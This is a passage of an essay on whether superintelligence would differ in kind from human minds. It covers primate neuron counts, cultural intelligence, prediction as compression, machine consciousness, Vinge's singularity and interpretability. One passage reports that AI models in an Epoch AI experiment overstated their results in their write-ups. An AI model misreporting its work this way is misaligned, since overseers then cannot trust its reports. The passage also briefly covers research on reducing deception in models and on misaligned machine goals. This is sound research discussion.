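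Penn and colleagues accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the human advantage as a matter of degree. They argue that human minds come closer than others to a physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols and combines them by rules. Their view is therefore closer to Darwin's than their title, "Darwin's Mistake", suggests. Differences of degree can add up to an ability that one species has and another lacks, just as small gains in accuracy let a worker finish long jobs that used to fail. Deciding whether a difference is one of degree or kind therefore wouldn't tell us whether a superintelligence could do things that people can't.

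### A primate brain with more neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates how many cells a brain has by dissolving the tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she uses counts from other primates to predict that a primate brain of 1.5 kg should have about 93 billion neurons. The human brain weighs about that much and has about 86 billion. Its cortex, the outer part most important for reasoning, has 16 billion, while the same method predicts 25 billion. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

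Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence does not justify a figure as precise as 86 billion neurons, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty does little to weaken Herculano-Houzel's conclusion, because even 99 billion would be only about 6% more than she predicts for a primate.

Primate brains are unusual in how little their size increases with the number of neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent's is about 35 times as large, while the same difference between primates makes the brain only about 11 times as large. Comparing brains by weight is therefore misleading. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, as Herculano-Houzel notes in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

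Bostrom writes that human brains probably have less raw computing power than those of elephants and some whales, which would mean that humans are more intelligent because their brains are better designed. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the elephant's brain, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex alone. If neurons in the cortex matter most for reasoning, humans may be ahead of elephants in quantity after all.

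Researchers disagree about whether the proportions of the human brain are special too. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's figures, which put the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, at nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel says that modern measurements have overturned the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is enlarged, though she allows that wiring and the sizes of particular areas may contribute to human abilities.

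By Herculano-Houzel's scaling rule, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Although the two ratios are about the same, gorillas live much as other primates do, while humans have built cities and telescopes. She suggests that abilities may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may also be a threshold.

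If growth is exponential, a further threefold increase should bring an even bigger gain than the last one, but if humans passed a threshold, it might bring no more than the step from baboon to gorilla did. Bostrom argues that minor changes in brain volume and wiring had major consequences in our ancestors, so the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have even more profound ones. That is reasonable if the extra neurons produced those consequences directly, but they may have mattered mainly because they let people learn from one another.

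### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

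| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for absorbing their group's knowledge, and that these skills later make the other human abilities possible. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

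They also consider whether humans are special in grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about physical causes. This interpretation would fit the view of Penn and colleagues at least as well.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children had only been talking for about a year. Human adults would do far better than these children on the physical tasks, but the experiment can't show how much of that improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain growth. Social skill alone is clearly not enough to develop technology. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and dogs have not developed any.

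Another experiment seemed to show chimpanzees outperforming adult humans. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young against nine university students, according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. Numerals appeared on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that the students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu were right about 80% of the time when the numerals stayed up for two-thirds of a second. When the numerals stayed up for 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

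However, Ayumu had practised extensively and the students had not. Cook and Wilson reported in 2010 that two students beat him by a wide margin after practising. Collins reviews this and later work in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and concludes that the claim of superior memory does not hold up. He estimates that chimpanzees can hold only about two items in working memory. One chimpanzee and two students are a very small sample, but they show that practice could explain the original result. Even in the original study, Ayumu's mother did worse than the students, according to National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task*.

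### Culture as the source of human power

In the essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) says that humanity owes its dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives much more of the credit to culture. Each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds a little, until the group has techniques that none of its members could have invented alone.

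In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local people ate, but probably did not prepare it the way that made it safe. Both men died. They were presumably no less intelligent than the people around them, but lacked the local knowledge.

The timing also supports Henrich. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, yet in that time people have gone from making spears to making spacecraft. So most of the difference in power between a modern engineer and an ape must have come from something other than changes in the brain.

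Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, and Hannes Rakoczy go further and guess that a child who somehow survived alone on a desert island would grow up with cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. No one could ethically run this experiment. Penn and colleagues quote the guess and reject it, because they think the difference between human and animal minds runs deeper than language or culture can explain. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, replies to them by asking whether external systems of symbols might produce the difference.

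Bostrom argues that culture alone does not explain human achievements. He accepts that technological civilisation would be impossible without large numbers of cooperating people, but many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. These abilities are much less developed in chimpanzees and dolphins that humans have trained intensively, and in ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies. He infers that human achievements depend to a large extent on specific features of the human brain.

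The isolated bands are weak evidence for this, as Bostrom partly concedes in a footnote. A band isolated today may speak a language and use tools that a much larger population developed. Even a band that had always been isolated would benefit from the discoveries of all its ancestors. In the reading group *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace said that if humans were merely unusually good at accumulating knowledge from one another, she saw no clear reason to expect isolated bands to have fewer abilities than they do.

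The trained chimpanzees are better evidence, because they have human teachers and tools and still don't learn what a schoolchild learns. Culture does seem to help apes. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) concludes that evidence from chimpanzees and orangutans supports the idea that "culture makes you smart". But culture has never brought an ape close to human abilities, so a brain that can absorb culture must be part of the explanation for the difference.

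The two explanations are compatible if a change in the brain made people much better at learning from each other, and the knowledge they accumulated over thousands of generations produced the rest of the difference between humans and apes. In that case, the original change in individual intelligence could have been fairly small. The difference in power between humans and apes would then be a poor guide to what one very intelligent machine could do on its own. However, AI systems start with much of recorded human culture, and their copies can share everything they learn, so they may be better than people at accumulating knowledge.

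### Whether there is another step to take

Extra size leads to a new kind of ability only if there is another threshold to cross. This matters because people who argue that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to apes often point out how much larger a machine could be than a brain. Similarly, heating ice from −10 °C to 10 °C melts it, but heating the water by another 20 degrees only makes it warmer. The water boils at 100 °C, but nobody could have predicted that just from watching the ice melt.

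Some people think language and abstraction were a one-time threshold. Defenders of this view on forums say a superintelligence would have more speed and memory than humans, but no new skill as important as the use of symbols. This view is close to Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. The theory of computation has a similar final threshold, because if the Church–Turing thesis is true, no machine can carry out an algorithm that a Turing machine can't.

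Humans have not fully taken that step, which weakens the precedent. Penn and colleagues say only that human minds approximate a symbol system, and it is easy to find where the approximation fails. Most people get lost in the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it only applies a familiar rule twice. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. A computer program can apply the same rule hundreds of times. So a mind could be much more capable than ours even if language was the last threshold, though mostly in what it can do in practice.

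Bostrom expects further steps are possible. He writes that if humans gained a new set of mental modules as useful as the ones for language, we would become superintelligent. His evidence includes narrow deficits such as congenital amusia, which leaves people unable to recognise simple tunes but normal in most other respects. Such deficits suggest that some talents need special circuits as well as general processing power, and that there may be useful circuits no human has.

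A member of Grace's reading group cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would process computer code the way the visual system processes scenes. A programmer with one might notice a bug as easily as other people notice that a picture is upside down. This would be extremely useful, but programmers can already prove code correct with known methods, though these are usually too slow to be worthwhile. The codic cortex would therefore let people do more in practice without giving them access to a new kind of idea. Bostrom's evidence makes it likely that humans lack some possible talents, but not that any of these would matter as much as language did.

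Bostrom also calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that niche by getting there first. Evolution usually works in small steps, so the first species to cross a threshold should be only just past it. This is a good argument that much more intelligent minds are possible, though *Homo sapiens* existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so starting a civilization took more than intelligence. The argument doesn't support a second threshold, because a mind can be far past one threshold without reaching another. But the fact that we see no minds more intelligent than ours doesn't support the one-threshold view either, because the first species able to discuss the question would see none however many thresholds remained.

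If Darwin and Suddendorf are right that many small improvements separate humans from apes, the comparison with apes better supports the case for superintelligence, because a superintelligence wouldn't need a second great leap. More small improvements could eventually put it as far above humans in practice as humans are above apes. It is hard to estimate how many it would take, because each improvement might bring less than the one before, and the species that could have shown the trend are extinct.

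## Whether higher intelligence is more pattern recognition on a shared consciousness

Many small improvements may separate humans from apes, and a popular view is that they were improvements in pattern recognition. On this view, thinking better means finding more patterns in more data, and a superintelligence would do what a good doctor or chess player does, with more experience and a bigger memory. People who hold this view often add that all minds share the same underlying awareness, so nothing in a superintelligence would be truly foreign to us.

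Whether higher intelligence is more pattern recognition and whether it rests on a shared consciousness are separate questions. A machine might find patterns without being aware of anything, and two creatures might have the same kind of awareness but think by different methods.

### Why prediction might be enough

An agent with a goal has to predict the results of its actions, which it can do only if the future resembles the past in some respect. According to the pattern claim, intelligence consists almost entirely of finding such resemblances.

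The theory behind this starts from the fact that predicting data and compressing it are the same ability. If a forecaster gave an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so expected outcomes take little space. Suppose a town keeps a log of 1,000 days, each marked dry or wet, and one day in ten is wet. At one bit per day, the log takes 1,000 bits. A clerk who knows only the proportion of wet days can shorten it to about 469 bits. If a forecaster with a barometer is 99% sure of each day's weather and is right 99% of the time, about 81 bits are enough for a reader who also has the barometer readings.

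Compression can require much more than noticing that two things look alike. Suppose a text contains many multiplications such as "4,817 times 9,236 is 44,489,812". A predictor could memorise the product of every pair of four-digit numbers, but that table would have 81 million entries, while a program that multiplies takes a few lines. A predictor that must be both small and accurate therefore does better to learn multiplication.

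Developers train language models to predict text by minimising this number of bits. Genewein and colleagues describe such training as approximating, with limited resources, the greatest possible compression of all data. A large enough predictor would have to capture the regularities behind the text, including those of arithmetic and physics.

A predictor still needs some way to act. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, plans by searching through every possible future, but Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that prediction could in principle replace most of this search. In a 2023 version by Catt and colleagues, the agent also predicts its own behaviour. For each possible next action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it then carried on as usual, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. This makes its behaviour slightly better than usual, which changes what it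 predicts about itself, and the process repeats.

Genewein and colleagues think these results somewhat support the idea that present training methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. The theory describes ideal predictors, while real models have limited memory and still struggle to plan and to learn on the job.

### What experts recognise

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) reaches a similar view from research on people. He treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best further a goal. Experts mostly do this by recognition. A firefighter who sees a typical garage fire knows at once what to aim for, which signs to watch and what should happen next. Novices instead weigh every option carefully, and they often choose badly because they don't know what is relevant.

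One of Sotala's examples comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

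In unfamiliar situations, experts can't rely on recognition alone, so they run a mental simulation. Before lifting someone with a rescue harness, a firefighter might imagine attaching it at different points and judge whether each would put dangerous force on the body. Sotala's account therefore includes both recognition and simulation, though learned patterns also determine what goes into the simulation. With practice, an expert comes to recognize results she once had to work out, much as planning becomes part of the predictor in the work by Catt and colleagues.

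More data does not always produce more skill, because people also need good feedback. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists perform badly. All of them see plenty of cases, but a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right.

Sotala thinks that a mind far better than people at learning to predict from little evidence would most likely be what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, not just a faster mind. Someone can therefore accept that intelligence is prediction at every level and still expect a machine to do things that humans in practice can't.

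### Deutsch's case against induction

The lieutenant's intuition saved his crew, but they would have needed to know about the basement to put the fire out. Deutsch thinks people never derive explanations of this kind from data. Like Popper, he denies that anyone gains knowledge by induction, which means inferring a general rule from repeated observations. In his view, people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses, partly by experiment.

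In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch discusses Bertrand Russell's story about a chicken that a farmer feeds every morning. The chicken concludes that he always will, but one day he wrings its neck. Deutsch points out that the same mornings would have supported the opposite prediction if the chicken had guessed that the farmer was fattening it up, so the data did not determine which explanation it should adopt.

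He also imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could use it to find out that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and design a better one. A defender of prediction can answer that an oracle that predicted *everything* would also predict what the engineers will write once they have solved the problem. That is true, but the oracle would have to find the explanation before anyone had written it down, and the two sides disagree about whether prediction can do that.

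Deutsch applies the same view to AI in his interview with Patel, who asks whether a network trained on financial history could make a trillion dollars. Deutsch says a program might profit from complicated trades that nobody else had noticed, but that most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone when most of them thought it wouldn't work. He thinks an artificial general intelligence could have had that idea but a narrower AI could not.

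Deutsch's objection works better against the chicken than against the theory of ideal prediction. Solomonoff's method starts with every computable hypothesis and reduces the weight of those that predict badly, rather than extracting a hypothesis from the data. This is quite close to conjecture and criticism. Deutsch would still object to the weights. He tells Patel that a successful experiment gives people more arguments against rival theories, which he prefers to saying that it makes a theory more probable.

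The larger difference is that a real system can't start with every hypothesis, so it has to come up with promising ones. Some AI systems do this by trial and error. In DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model varies the best ones. These systems have found new mathematical constructions. They conjecture and criticise in a simple way, but only where somebody has supplied a test that a computer can run.

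Both sides can be right if they mean different things by "pattern recognition". In the narrow sense, it means matching a new case to stored ones, and Deutsch is right that this can't produce a new theory. In the wide sense, it covers finding any regularity that a program could express, including the laws of physics. It is then plausible that higher intelligence is more pattern recognition, but this no longer implies that a superintelligence would be familiar to us. Some of those regularities may be impossible for any human to find, or to hold in mind after being shown them.

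### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific possible limit that they call the abstraction barrier, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. Current models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be able to recombine these concepts but not to form new ones from raw data.

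If a shared consciousness exists, the claim that AI has only more of what humans have would be nearly true of any single system of the present kind. Such a system would have superhuman speed and memory but would think in human concepts. A large group of them might still amount to a superintelligence.

They illustrate the barrier with a model trained on as much text as current ones, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but people who had read the same texts and done no experiments wouldn't have got there either. Much of the evidence that led to relativity came from measurements of electricity, magnetism and light that nobody had yet made. The example therefore shows a lack of data at least as much as an inability to form concepts.

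In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a fairer test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said that AI systems in 2025 clearly could not.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished three levels of creativity, which help make the barrier more precise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of concepts, as DeepMind's program AlphaGo did in 2016 with a move that surprised expert Go players. Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory. Genewein and colleagues say AI has arguably achieved mainly the first two so far.

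### What AI discovered in 2026, and what it missed

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would be a harder test of this argument. The conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, concerns equations of the form x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> = b, in arithmetic that wraps around at some number p as a clock does at 12. If all the equations can be true together, they are easy to solve. One picks a value for one variable, works out the variables linked to it, and continues from there. Khot conjectured that if only 99% of the equations can be true together, then for large enough p it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems.

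In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. It was one of 372 results from an internal model. Aaronson (2026) writes in his post *The Mathocalypse* that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and spent about three hours of heavy computing on each. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told him that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

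A code here is a way of writing a message with so much redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. The Hadamard code has an entry for every possible selection of the message's bits, which is 1 if the selection contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. For the message 10, the first bit alone gives 1, the second alone gives 0, both together give 1, and selecting neither gives 0. A checker can test whether the entries for two single bits add up to the entry for the pair, as they do here (1 + 0 = 1). A 20-bit message becomes more than a million entries.

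By the end of October, Moshkovitz was describing the new construction as "Hadamard with a noise test". Specialists had long known both the Hadamard code and noise tests, which check, roughly, how entries change with small changes to the positions being read. The construction therefore fits combinational or exploratory creativity. But her first reaction shows that the combination was far from obvious to an expert in the field, so matching stored examples is a poor description of what the model did.

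An earlier AI result draws more clearly on human work. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI produced a counterexample. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter proof and say that the argument relies crucially on ideas attributable, "at least in retrospect", to several earlier mathematicians.

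Human discoveries often build on earlier ideas too. Einstein built general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed for other purposes, so finding earlier ideas in a result does not show that a machine rather than a person produced it. However, neither AI result refutes Lerchner's barrier, because people had supplied the questions and the basic concepts, and the model did not have to form concepts from raw observations in either case.

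AI did much worse when Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares models' inventions with a recent human method that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing but achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

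Differences in feedback may explain the contrast. A conjecture specifies exactly what to prove, and a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct. A request for a better training method gives no indication of where to look, and each experiment costs money and produces a noisy result. This would fit Sotala's account of where human experts become good. But the experiment covered only one invention, and the comparison was demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded. Many human research teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good.

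Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme got the opposite result on better-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception, measured by public benchmarks. An agent could propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and see the score. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

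Eight hours is very little time for research, so this does not show that the agents are better inventors than people. But together with Epoch's result, it suggests that present systems are good at finding improvements when the goal is clear and the tests are quick, and much worse at finding a new direction when the goal is unclear and the tests are slow. Neither experiment shows that this weakness is permanent.

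### One kind of consciousness, or only one

"Shared consciousness" can mean that every mind has its own consciousness of the same kind, the way two people share a blood type. It can also mean that all minds take part in a single consciousness, the way two people share a bank account.

Deutsch comes close to the first view, since his argument about love implies that a machine could have human feelings too.

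*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the more cautious claim that if consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, then an artificial system with the same internal organisation as a conscious one is also conscious. The paper does not claim that consciousness depends on this, or that ordinary computers have the right organisation. Even if the paper is right, a superintelligence with a very different design might have no consciousness or a different kind.

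The physicist Erwin Schrödinger held that there is only one consciousness, and the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup defends a version of this view today. But if one consciousness underlies both Einstein and a newborn baby, it doesn't explain why their abilities differ, so we can't use it to predict how far a machine's abilities could exceed ours.

Treating mind as the basis of reality also doesn't guarantee that machines have minds. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) starts from such a position and still denies that AI is conscious. It compares a simulated mind with a simulated kidney, which doesn't filter blood, and a simulated storm, which doesn't get the computer wet. But a simulated calculator does add numbers. The comparison settles the question only if consciousness is more like filtering blood than like adding, which is the point in dispute. A correct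 proof from a simulated mathematician is still a correct proof, so intelligence, at least as Bostrom defines it, is clearly like adding.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a different argument against machine consciousness, which comes from Lerchner. Suppose a circuit's output has a high voltage only when both its inputs do. If a high voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes "and", since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a low voltage stands for 1, the same circuit computes "or". So what a device computes depends on a mapmaker who assigns the symbols. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes a mind with experience and cannot produce one.

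A defender of machine consciousness can reply that the circuit's reaction to its inputs is what matters, and that changing the labels does not affect it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* therefore asks critics to name the physical structure that a machine lacks and explain why consciousness needs it.

Lerchner's argument also underlies his abstraction barrier, since he thinks new concepts require an experiencing agent to connect the world to symbols. This creates a testable connection between the two halves of the pattern-and-consciousness view. If a robot formed useful new scientific concepts from camera images without human descriptions, either it would have experiences or Lerchner would be wrong about what concepts require.

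Talking to a machine is a weak test of whether it has experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* quotes Richard Dawkins telling an AI system, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that this kind of inference is too quick, since a system's ability to play the part of a conscious subject doesn't prove that one exists. It accepts that speech and structure can count as evidence, and that engineers may one day build a conscious machine. But one first has to say what the subject would be. With a chatbot, it might be the trained model, one running copy, or the character in a conversation.

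### Pearce's wider definition of superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves out conscious experience, and so does the Legg-Hutter score. If a conscious agent and an unconscious one always acted alike, they would have the same score.

The philosopher David Pearce thinks such definitions leave out most of intelligence. In an extract from *The Biointelligence Explosion* on the blog Qualia Computing, he lists six requirements for what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence. Only one of them covers the pattern-matching and rule-following that IQ tests measure. He considers these abilities necessary for advanced technology but not sufficient. The other requirements are a unified experience of the world, a self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, and the ability to explore and reason in many states of consciousness. These states include dreams, echolocation,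 psychedelic states and kinds of experience no creature has yet had.

Pearce thinks faster computers clearly help with pattern-matching but is unsure whether they help with his other requirements for intelligence. Machines can meet the practical side of some of these requirements, whether or not they are conscious. For example, he says intelligent action is impossible without a simulation of the environment in almost real time. Driverless cars combine data from several sensors into a model of the street and act on it.

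Exploring conscious states is the hardest requirement to meet through performance alone. If people can learn some facts about an experience only by having it, an unconscious machine could not learn those facts for itself. Whether it would then fall short of Bostrom's definition depends on how much of what people care about involves exploring conscious states. The machine could still surpass people in mathematics, engineering and medicine.

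### If machines are conscious, and if they are not

If AI systems never become conscious, a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind, because it would lack the consciousness that every human has. That difference would not by itself make it more powerful or harder to understand. For example, a person can learn from a proof whether or not the system that found it was conscious.

Even if AI systems become conscious in the same way as people, their abilities could far exceed ours. A two-year-old presumably has the same basic kind of consciousness as a physicist, and a chimpanzee may have it too, but neither can understand quantum theory.

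A third possibility, which Pearce's view allows, is that a superintelligent machine has kinds of experience that humans lack. The claim of a shared consciousness would then be false, even if all the machine's thinking were pattern recognition. People might be unable to imagine its experiences, just as they apparently can't imagine what echolocation feels like to a bat. But engineers built sonar without knowing what that feels like, so people might still understand what such a machine did and use its discoveries.

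## Whether a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding

People who call a superintelligence incomprehensible may mean that nobody could predict what it would do, explain how it works, or understand what it discovers. Each of these can be true without the others. Bakers relied on yeast to raise dough for thousands of years before anyone knew how yeast works. A programmer can explain every line of her program for calculating pi, but she can't say what the billionth digit is until the program prints it.

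### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge's claim is mainly about foresight. Natural selection solves problems slowly, because each change is tested by whether animals live or die. Vinge pointed out that humans can imagine "what-ifs" instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such simulations much faster again, and to change the world as much as the rise of humans did. Forecasts about society depend on models of how people behave, and he argued that those models would be useless once greater minds drive events.

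His evidence came from science-fiction writers, who had once been able to set their strangest futures millions of years ahead. By 1993, he said, their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable within decades, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". But novelists have to imagine a future in detail, including its characters, conversations and streets. Someone with a narrower question, such as whether the machines will need more electricity, may be able to see much further ahead.

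In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) softened the claim, describing what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is much easier to defend than "unknowable".

### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge from a dozen or so writers and scientists. Bostrom's reply split "the singularity" into three claims. Verticality means technological progress becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means somebody creates minds far beyond the human level. Unpredictability means people beforehand can know almost nothing about what comes next. Bostrom thought the first two could be true and the third false, since Unpredictability implies that nobody could acquire such knowledge, however hard they tried.

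Bostrom predicted that a civilisation run by superintelligences would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents were competing, economics would explain part of their behaviour. A forecaster could also start from the values of the people likely to build the first superintelligence, because a very powerful mind would arrange the world to suit whatever values it had. One of Bostrom's examples was a machine whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. Even if nobody understood its engineering, anyone who knew its purpose could predict that it would make a large number of benches.

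The forecast based on the builders' values is the least reliable of these, because it assumes that the builders succeed in putting their values into the machine. Bostrom allowed for a "serious mistake" at this step. If mistakes are likely, the forecaster also has to predict them.

Anders Sandberg, another contributor, had distinguished three conceptions of the singularity. In a transcension, people or their successors turn into something completely different and unknowable. At an inflexion point, progress stops accelerating and starts to slow, as in the middle of an S-shaped curve. A prediction horizon is the date beyond which people today can't foresee much because events become too strange.

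A prediction horizon limits what people can foresee, but they may still understand the events once they happen. Nobody in 1926 foresaw online dating, but its users understand it. The horizon also moves forward with time. The difficulty Vinge's fellow writers had with their plots is evidence for such a horizon, but does little to support a transcension.

Vinge compared humans after the singularity to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't understand anything abstract, whereas humans have general language and a growing science of minds. He saw no barrier to understanding the future, only the usual "fog of possibilities". This is close to Deutsch's position and depends on the same unproven assumption, that general language was the last big step.

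Hal Finney, a programmer, made an argument that holds even if Hanson is wrong about this. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he argued that people might be like ants to such minds and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants do with humans. An ant colony that keeps sending foragers to a picnic site is correctly predicting that people will leave food there, without understanding what a picnic is.

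### Predicting the result of a chess game but not the moves

Chess players can put a number on this sort of prediction. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

if a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. Suppose a club player rated 2,000 sits down against a program rated 3,600. The program's expected score is 0.9999, so she can be almost certain of the result before the first move.

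She can't predict the program's moves, though. If she could, she could play them herself and would be as strong as the program. As the program gets stronger, she becomes surer of the result but worse at guessing the moves that will lead to it.

Her forecast depends on knowing what the program is trying to do and that it is much better at chess than she is. If somebody has secretly set the program to lose, she will be wrong. She also can't predict much besides the result, such as whether her queen will survive until move 30. Similarly, people might be sure that a superintelligence would wipe out a disease but have no idea what else it would change along the way.

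The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also wrote for Hanson's collection, said that prediction rarely means certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the two outcomes were plainly not equally likely. By this standard, a world with superintelligence is partly predictable.

### Whether calling the future unknowable stops inquiry

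Several of the 1998 contributors thought Vinge's claim did harm. Bostrom wrote that building unpredictability into the definition of the singularity tends to create "a mental block". Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous version of the singularity because it ends discussion. In his view, people say that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards and stop there, just as some believers stop at "It is the Will of God". He added that it makes people feel helpless.

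Bostrom's best argument was practical. If nobody could know anything about how present actions would affect what happens after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

Yudkowsky answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He wrote that he couldn't model the singularity, yet he answered "Yes" when he asked himself whether it was a good thing, which he couldn't judge without knowing something about what it would be like.

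But Yudkowsky then spent decades studying how superintelligent machines might behave, and came to think they would probably kill everyone. Vinge kept writing novels about the future. So in these cases the mental block was temporary or never formed. There is also little sign that talk of an unknowable future slowed the building of AI, which continued throughout. Bostrom and Sandberg give good reasons not to argue this way, but they don't show that the belief has held up progress.

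### How the mind works

The developers of an AI model can read every number in it, whereas nobody can take a living brain apart and measure the strength of every connection. The model is still hard to understand because it contains billions of numbers and nobody chose them one by one.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, had some encouraging results in late 2026. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 90% of the artificial neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He disputes the standard view that most neurons mix several unrelated concepts. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

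Knowing each neuron's job is still a long way from knowing why a model reached a conclusion, just as somebody can know every word in a contract and miss what it commits her to. There is also a difficulty that would get worse with a superintelligence. A researcher names a neuron's job by noticing what its strongest inputs have in common. If they share something for which she has no concept, she will probably file the neuron under noise. (If cognitive closure exists, some neurons might stay in that file for good.)

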